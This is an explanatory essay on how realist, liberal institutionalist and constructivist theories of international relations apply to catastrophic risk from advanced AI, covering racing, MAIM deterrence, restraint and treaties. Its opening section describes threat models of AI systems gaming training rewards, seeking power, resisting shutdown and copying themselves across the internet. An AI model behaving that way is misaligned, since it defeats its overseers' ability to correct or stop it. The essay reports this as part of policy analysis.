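# International relations theories and strategies for catastrophic risk from advanced AI

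## Advanced AI, catastrophic risk and the three schools of international relations

International relations theory, a branch of political science, explains why states arm, fight, trade, and sign and keep treaties. Three schools have dominated it since the Second World War, and Foreign Affairs' *How to Put IR Theory Into Practice* traces current arguments about American foreign policy back to them. Realists explain state behaviour by power and the search for security under anarchy, the absence of a world government. Liberal institutionalists argue that self-interested states can cooperate when institutions supply information, monitoring and repeated dealings. Constructivists argue that shared ideas, identities and norms shape how states understand their interests. The schools give different advice on whether a government should race to develop advanced AI, sign treaties about it or build norms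 against it.

Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, which lead in AI and have nuclear weapons.

### Three catastrophes that cross borders

Loss of control is an outcome in which advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the problem to training. Developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training is only weak evidence that a system has the intended goal, since many different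 goals can produce it. Whatever the goal, more power and resources would help to achieve it and a shutdown would prevent it, so a system much cleverer than its operators would have reason to resist them, even without malice or consciousness. How likely this is remains controversial. The harm would not stay in the country that built the system, because software can copy itself across the internet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call it a public cost because it falls on both the developer and the rival.

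AI could lead to war between great powers, the oldest of the three worries, in several ways. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up military automation, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. They add that governments can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals could each enter a confrontation believing they would win. A government might also fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear-armed ones. That fear could prompt a preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the risk that the existing dispute over the island will escalate.

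The last danger is mass-casualty misuse. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, ranks it above great-power war as a threat from AGI because individuals and small groups could gain the means to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Baele and Bukhari, in *Charting AI IR*, recount how a company using AI for drug discovery found thousands of previously unknown neurotoxic agents that could serve as chemical weapons. But given the practical barriers to producing such weapons, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, remain unsure how much AI raises the real-world risk. Misuse crosses borders because a group in one country can use a model from a second to attack a third, and because an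 engineered pathogen would spread wherever people travel.

Steps to reduce one of these dangers can worsen another. Bombing a rival's data centres might prevent a loss of control but could also start a nuclear war. Racing to keep a rival from dominating leaves less time for safety research.

### Why states that want the same thing may fail to get it

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them, rather than disorder. If one government signs a limit on training AI systems and then breaks it, no world police force can enter its data centres. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states therefore cannot guarantee their own promises, but also that anarchy has accompanied both arms races and arms control, and both trade wars and tariff truces. Anarchy alone therefore does not determine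 whether states will compete or cooperate over AI.

One of its effects is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard account, and it includes a naval example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at itself. Jervis thought the British were right about this but overlooked the threat their own navy already posed to Germany. An AI programme that finds software flaws for defence could alarm a rival in the same way, since the same flaws are useful for attack.

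States may also care about how a gain is divided. Suppose an agreement to share AI research would add 4 per cent to one country's output and 8 per cent to its rival's. Both countries would make absolute gains, meaning that each would be better off than before. But the first country would lose in relative gains, which compare a state's gain with its rival's, and may refuse the agreement for that reason. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post by a doctoral student in international relations, describes the same concern in arms control, where each side in a nuclear reduction asks whether it is giving up more than the other.

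Two games help show when restraint is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both would rather stay silent together than inform on each other. In the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each hunter would most like to share the stag, but may chase a passing rabbit for fear that someone else will do so first. The table applies Jervis's rankings to two states deciding whether to race for advanced AI, where 1 is the outcome a state likes best.

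| Outcome for one state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 4 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. Which one applies therefore depends largely on whether a government would rather win a race alone or have nobody race. The risk of losing control of AI makes winning alone less attractive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign each side a value of 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone, which ranks the top two outcomes as in a stag hunt. These values reflect their judgement rather than measurement, and a government that thinks the risk is small would rank the outcomes differently.

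How bad the worst outcome would be also matters. Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A hunter who will starve tonight without food takes the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait and see. Similarly, a state that could survive being cheated need not react to every ambiguous sign. Cooperation is also easier when players expect to meet again, because they can punish a betrayal later. But states face a difficulty that the hunters do not, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

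Verification lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, which reduces the danger of being cheated. Inspectors can count missile silos, for example. AI is harder to inspect because it has low distinguishability, meaning that outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The same chips, and often the same model, can serve a hospital or an air force.

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, and it can matter even where nobody enforces it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the example of the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. The example also shows the limits of norms, since the United States kept using the mines. A taboo is a norm so strong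 that hardly anyone considers breaking it. Many scholars consider the use of nuclear or chemical weapons taboo.

### What the three schools assume

Realists start from anarchy and fear. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of modern realism, compared states to firms in a market because both must survive before they can pursue other goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, Waltz argued that anarchy limits cooperation because states are unsure of each other's intentions and worry about becoming dependent on others who gain more from cooperating. Realists disagree about how much power states want. Defensive realists, including Waltz, think states want enough for security. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think powerful states aim for dominance because they can't know in advance how much power will be enough.

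Liberal institutionalists accept anarchy and self-interest but are more hopeful about cooperation. Robert Keohane used game theory to show that states can come to see their interests more broadly when institutions bring them together repeatedly. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) attribute much of the variation in cooperation to three conditions: how far interests overlap, how much the players value future dealings, and how many players there are. Institutions can also link issues, so a government tempted to cheat on an arms agreement may hesitate if its partners would respond with tariffs.

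Constructivists think both of these accounts take too much for granted. Alexander Wendt argued that self-help, in which states rely on their own strength, results from how states have treated one another rather than from anarchy itself, and so could change. The United States would respond very differently to the same AI system if Britain had it than if China did. States' interests also change. Nineteenth-century great powers counted colonies among their national interests, but few governments would now. Constructivists therefore pay close attention to how issues are described, and in particular to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

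| School | Core assumption | Expectation | On racing | On treaties | On norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, offensive branch | Only dominance makes a state safe | Great powers seek the largest lead they can get | Race, and hold rivals back | Sign those that preserve a lead | Give them little weight |
| Realism, defensive branch | States need enough security, and overreaching provokes rivals | Races that nobody wanted, and restraint where states feel safe | Keep a deterrent and avoid provoking a race | Accept limits if a breach would not be fatal | Use them to signal intentions |
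| Liberal institutionalism | States can gain from cooperation despite self-interest | Agreements last where cheating is visible and costly | Slow down together | Build inspection, penalties and links to other issues | Use them to support formal rules |
| Constructivism | Shared ideas shape what states want | Behaviour changes when identities and descriptions change | Contest the idea that there is a race | Use negotiations to spread standards | Build them early |

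The last three columns involve some inference. Raymond (2011), in *Can Constructivism Improve Foreign Policy Practice?*, warns against confusing explanation with prescription. A realist who expects states to race does not necessarily want them to.

Scholars also disagree within each school. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau attributed the struggle for power to human nature, which Waltz left out of his theory. Some scholars also combine ideas from different schools. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the opposition between norms and rational calculation, since campaigners calculate carefully how to change what others think is proper. Rendall and colleagues reason much like defensive realists, from power shifts and the security dilemma, and recommend joint research on AI safety. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, discusses a book on AI by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala, who conclude that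 no single school can capture the whole subject and recommend combining the schools.

That book also treats AI as narrow, meaning systems confined to particular tasks. Until recently, most international relations scholars who wrote about AI did the same, and wrote about its military uses. Baele and Bukhari find that this work turned first to warfare, then to rules for autonomous weapons and to strategy. The field also covered non-military topics. Bode's literature review, translated into Arabic as *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Some scholars did write about superintelligence, such as Tinnirello in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. But anyone who wants to know what the schools imply for superintelligence must often extend arguments made about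 battleships, missiles or tariffs.

### Five premises on which the advice depends

Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions.

1. Does a lead in advanced AI give a lasting, decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival? Fearon thinks not. A defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its systems from networks, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike in real conditions. Other analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect.

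2. Do governments believe that loss of control would ruin the winner as well as the loser? The belief matters here, since leaders act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues see concern rising, but the open letters and polls they cite mostly record what scientists and the public think. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

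3. Can states verify limits without exposing secrets? Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt it. Civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose making military systems visibly distinct, for example through separate hardware.

4. Do norms and shared descriptions change what states want? A sceptic can reply that governments merely dress up existing interests in moral language, as the historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939. The two views predict different things only when a norm and an interest conflict, which makes good evidence scarce.

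5. Is there time for institutions or norms to form? Miles Brundage, another contributor to that collection, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer. If AI then speeds up its own development, states could pass from AGI to superintelligence before diplomats had finished a first draft.

The offensive realist case for racing depends on AI giving the winner a decisive advantage, because a smaller gain would not justify the danger. It also assumes that a careful leader can manage the risk of losing control, since coming first is no protection if the winner is likely to be ruined too. The defensive realist case for restraint rests mainly on the view that AI would not give a decisive advantage, because a state whose nuclear deterrent will survive a rival's breakthrough can accept falling behind for a while. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection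 by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government that believes a rival could launch one may attack first to prevent it.

The liberal institutionalist case depends on governments sharing a fear of losing control of AI, or at least some other common interest, and on workable verification and enough time to build it. It also relies on repeated dealings, in which a victim of cheating can retaliate in the next round. A victim could not do so if one successful breach gave the cheater permanent supremacy.

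Constructivist strategies can work only if norms and descriptions affect what states want. Governments don't already have to be convinced that losing control of AI would ruin everyone, since persuading them of this is part of the strategy. Time is a harder constraint, because persuasion can be slow and a norm has to win over a critical mass of states before it spreads widely.

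## The realist argument: racing, deterrence and restraint

Realists agree that states must look after their own security because nobody else will, but they have proposed three different strategies for advanced AI. One is to race for dominance, another is to deter rivals from racing by threatening to sabotage their projects, and the third is to hold back as long as the rival does. The choice among them depends mostly on whether a lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, and on how the rival would react if it saw such a lead coming.

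### Racing for dominance

*The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), by John Mearsheimer, is the main statement of offensive realism. Like most realists, Mearsheimer starts from anarchy and uncertainty about other states' intentions, which can change faster than a state can build an army. He concludes that a state is safest when no other can threaten it, so great powers look for chances to gain power at each other's expense. In practice they settle for dominating their own region, because oceans protect distant rivals and nuclear weapons protect the states that have them. Mearsheimer's one exception is a state with clear nuclear superiority, which could dominate the whole world because it could destroy its rivals without suffering serious retaliation.

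Superintelligence might be that exception. Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in 2019, and Rendall and colleagues draw on that work when they write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. If this is possible, an offensive realist would advise each great power to try to gain that advantage first, assume that the others are trying too, and not rely on anyone's promise to stop. A government that was merely frightened, not aggressive, would reach the same conclusion.

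Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing that later critics most often answer. *Situational Awareness*, his essay series from June 2024, predicted that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and that states without it would be at the mercy of those that had it. Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent, so he argued that the United States had to stay ahead. He also saw the risk of losing control of AI as a reason to race. With a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems were rapidly designing their own successors. It could use that time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whereas a country level with its rival could not delay without falling behind. Washington could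 then use its strength to negotiate and oversee an international safety regime.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites two similar proposals from that year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman classify the reasoning behind these proposals as defensive realism, because the advocates want to stop an adversary from winning rather than to expand. But Mearsheimer argues that if only dominance makes a state safe, even a state that wants only safety must seek dominance.

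Aschenbrenner's plan has several weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues note that it seems to assume China would not attack before the United States had carried it out. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also need leaders who wanted to use the country's lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States just as easily as it could restrain a foreign one.

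The lead might also be too small to leave time for safety work. Spies could copy a finished model for a fraction of its development cost, and Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Stricter secrecy would slow the work and might drive away the best researchers. It would also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to attack.

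Some analysts who favour competition reject the idea that the AI race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to build AGI first. NIPP, an American defence think tank, also treats AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one between industrial bases. It opposes a joint slowdown because China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up. This case for competing does not depend on AI giving anyone a decisive advantage, so most of the objections to Aschenbrenner do not undermine it. But it also gives a government much less reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of AI, because a country could survive coming second.

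### Deterring a bid for dominance

Realists expect states to balance against any state that threatens to dominate them, for example by arming or forming alliances. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to AI, arguing that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence and that fear of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

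Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI might produce weapons that let one state overpower others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, or might end nuclear deterrence as well, giving that state a "strategic monopoly". A rival would have reason to fear a project to build such AI because its own survival would be at risk whether the developers kept control of the AI or lost it, and losing control would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that such a project would be easy to find and hard to protect. Building data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not protect them from insiders or hackers. A government should therefore expect that any capable rival that considers its project too dangerous will disable it.

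This arrangement would require governments only to recognise the position they are in, not to sign a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer it to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond.

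Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, but they want governments to maintain it deliberately. They propose that each side make clear how it would respond to different provocations and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that both would stay vulnerable. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will buy time and that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will accept verification to avoid sabotage.

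Critics soon questioned whether the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of RAND, set out objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Mazarr has since restated and extended in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* draws on critics from both organisations and on the replies to them. It reduces the argument to three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The example has the United States in the lead, but the logic would be the same with the countries reversed.

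| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% | China would not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
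| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It might think China was bluffing, or manage to protect its projects |

Delaney multiplies the three probabilities and gets about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI in this way. The same numbers imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China will carry out serious sabotage and the United States will refuse to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who recommends MAIM has to weigh the second outcome against the first.

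How rivals respond to each other depends largely on whether they can see each other's progress. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a foreign AI programme would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is less pessimistic, since China is good at espionage and American companies are unlikely to keep it out. But predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is harder than finding out what a laboratory has built. Influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. China may notice too late if progress is very fast, though the United States may never gain a decisive lead if progress is slow. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably leave China time to respond.

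Red lines are also hard to draw, because an AI project, unlike a nuclear strike, involves no obvious event that marks the point at which it becomes intolerable. The United States could add computing power gradually without ever giving China a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that deterrence can survive some ambiguity. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that NATO would not respond. China could also begin with minor sabotage to show where its limits lay. The NATO comparison is imperfect, because a government that misjudges one air incursion can correct itself at the next but may not get a second chance if it waits too long to act on superintelligence.

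The hardest problem is escalation. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because less violent sabotage would be enough. Delaney adds that starting small would leave time to negotiate, but that an attack on AI might look more aggressive than its planners intended, because the economy and the armed forces depend on the same infrastructure. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that the threat could encourage a state to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it might be able to prevent the strike.

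Mazarr also disputes the nuclear analogy. Mutual assured destruction was fairly stable because enough of each superpower's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, would depend on states being ready to strike first. This objection is persuasive, although it is weaker if states stick to quiet sabotage that does not threaten anyone's nuclear forces.

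As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, monitor those programmes closely and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. His proposal centres on resilience, the ability of a country's AI industry and wider society to absorb an attack and keep working. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry harder to cripple. Both proposals conflict directly with MAIM, which depends on keeping data centres vulnerable. They also assume a different path to superintelligence. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would offer anyone control of the world. If progress were sudden, resilience would protect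 the leader's project when its rivals had the most reason to want it stopped.

### Holding back

Defensive realists start from the security dilemma. Charles Glaser argued in the 1990s that cooperation can be a form of self-help, because arming can provoke others. A state can prefer arms control without trusting its rival's good intentions if it concludes that an arms race would leave it less secure.

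Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence by starting from the racers' own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to advance very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and the technology would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that governments are well informed, fairly rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both hold, a race would expose a state to three dangers in succession.

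The first risk of racing is war. If an American project would soon leave China unable to retaliate, China would have good reason to see the project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited attack. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. China might also refrain from attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead that let it slow down for safety. This argument is the most direct reply to Aschenbrenner, because a lead large enough to allow time for caution is also large enough to provoke an attack.

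A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if AI would give a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every army on earth would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. The rapid leap needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop new safeguards, and a race would draw money and researchers away from that work.

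If the state kept control, a few people inside it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over others. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use it to stage a coup. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, but a fast, secret project would be a poor way to do so.

A government may still race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that regards these outcomes as equally bad will go ahead, even though it is risking human extinction. The way to change its decision is to convince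 it that China will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the situation as a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman add that verification can be imperfect, because neither side needs complete confidence in the other. A government would need more confidence the worse it considered falling behind to be, compared with being caught in a race. Katzke and Futerman consider a race so dangerous that the two outcomes are almost equally bad, but a government that expected to win would see a larger difference and demand more proof. Their optimism also depends on premise 3, that states can verify limits without exposing secrets. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work because it would need the very largest data centres, but concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this.

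Rendall and colleagues also recommend restraint, but they don't assume that superintelligence would be decisive. They object to a race because the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. The risk of losing comes partly from provoking China. They see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but American talk of a race could lead it to try.

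They worry that a race would tempt governments to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state falling further behind might find automation attractive. They also connect loss of control to the unilateralist's curse. If several governments each judge whether it is safe to proceed, the least cautious one decides for everybody, so even a group of mostly careful states would be in danger.

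Rendall and colleagues prefer modest remedies. They doubt that limits on AI development can last indefinitely, because improved algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety research would also signal that a government did not want a race. It is hard to tell which research is safe to share, however, because a method that makes AI easier to control may also make it more useful to an army.

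### Would AI end mutual nuclear vulnerability?

Premise 1 matters to all three strategies. James Fearon examines it most closely, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that an AI-enabled state could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or by building an almost perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and thousands of separate steps would have to go right. If there were only a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance of all of them working would be about 37 per cent. Without realistic tests, an attacker would not know how reliable each step was. Fearon concludes that leaders would struggle to know whether to believe an AI's simulations, however good they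 were.

The defender would also respond. It could disconnect, or air-gap, its command systems and make its plans unpredictable. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI, however intelligent, could predict the result without information about the toss. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, states could move their missile submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

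Defence would be harder still, because even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon also notes that governments fail to stop drug smuggling despite enormous efforts, and asks why they would do better at stopping small nuclear devices at ports and borders.

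North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Now its small nuclear arsenal protects it from invasion, and the United States has not been able to force it to stop developing weapons. Fearon infers that even spectacular economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer or freely coerce a nuclear-armed rival. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and a weaker side can win if it cares more.

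This is good evidence that wealth and conventional strength do not cancel out nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about a technology aimed at the weapons themselves. Fearon concedes that AI could help a state defeat opponents without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also accepts that better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan, and that even a partial threat to a state's nuclear forces could start an arms race as it tried to restore them. His countermeasures, he admits, would fail against an AI able to manipulate or control a country's leaders, although he considers this fanciful.

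Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that humans wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to support racing, because it is just as uncertain whether superintelligence would give its owner a usable advantage before a rival reacted or the owner lost control.

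Fearon also expects delays between designing a weapon and using it. A state must fund and build even a brilliantly designed weapon and train its military to use it, which gives rivals time to respond. His argument is therefore strongest if AI improves over years, rather than very suddenly, and the threatened state takes the danger seriously enough to maintain its defences. On present evidence, a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power looks unlikely, but the argument is based on existing weapons and nobody has tested it against superintelligence.

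### Fear, speed and preventive attack

War could come even if Fearon is right, since leaders may believe otherwise. According to Mueller, leaders would attack only if AI gave them a motive, such as fear that a rival was about to become overwhelmingly powerful, and they decided that attacking was better than waiting. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows that desperate governments sometimes choose a terrible gamble because the alternative looks worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might reason the same way.

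Mueller emphasises that a state is more likely to attack if it expects a rival to win the race and monopolise the technology. He also cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the possibility that a state that already has AGI attacks others to protect its advantage. The leader in a race may therefore be as dangerous as the state behind it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An attack would also be more tempting if it was cheap and the attacker expected to remain anonymous. Mueller observes that retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might be willing to lose its own weaker AI programme to destroy a stronger one.

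Other conditions would make an attack less likely. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to attack over it. China may prefer to let American companies take the lead, then copy their work and apply it better. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962. Fearon doubts that a leader would coolly plan a first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

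Mueller suggests protecting AI facilities, threatening to retaliate and reassuring rivals, but these measures can conflict. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to show that it has no plans for domination. He also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, which requires almost no sacrifice. Aschenbrenner's prediction of complete dominance was meant to persuade Americans to race, but a Chinese leader who believed it would have a reason to attack.

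Scholars also disagree about whether slower progress would make war less likely. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while each was deeply uncertain about the other. A long wait for AGI would prolong this kind of uncertainty, while AGI itself could reduce it by helping leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon. If both sides used similar forecasts, they might be less likely to go to war by mistake.

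Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Developers in a hurry neglect safety, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Armed forces could face a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people understand what is happening, much as trading programs helped cause the sudden stock market crash of 2010. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop theories of deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but the balance of power in AI could shift within weeks or months.

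Kreps and Brundage disagree less than this suggests, because Kreps wants progress to be open as well as fast. Governments would need to see published test results and the scale of each other's computing power. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy. Fast progress without openness would create the uncertainty that Kreps fears, along with the haste that worries Brundage. Her argument therefore supports rapid development only if the competing governments first find a way to keep track of each other's progress.

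## The liberal institutionalist argument: treaties, inspection and shared rules

Two governments that want to slow down AI development need a way to keep track of each other. Liberal institutionalists think treaties, inspections and shared rules can provide one, and can give governments more to gain from keeping a promise than from breaking it. For advanced AI, that depends mainly on what inspectors could see and how much a government could gain by cheating before anyone noticed.

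### How institutions make promises worth keeping

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of international trade, money and oil, gives the fullest statement of the theory. It distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Governments are in harmony when each one's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. They cooperate when their policies would otherwise conflict and they change them to take account of what the others want. Rivalry between the United States and China therefore doesn't prove that they can't cooperate over AI.

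The two governments might still have nothing to agree on. Oye calls this deadlock, where at least one side prefers open competition to mutual restraint and no institution can help. He advises observers of a conflict to consider deadlock first, before asking why the states failed to realise a common interest. An AI treaty therefore requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to a race. This raises premise 2 again, whether they believe that losing control of AI would ruin the winner too.

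Even states that would both gain from a deal may fail to make one. Keohane explains why with an example based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000 by drying indoors, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and each ends up $5,000 better off. But this solution requires clear rules about liability, full information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane concludes that governments have a reason to build arrangements that partly make up for their absence. Political scientists call these arrangements regimes, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in a particular area.

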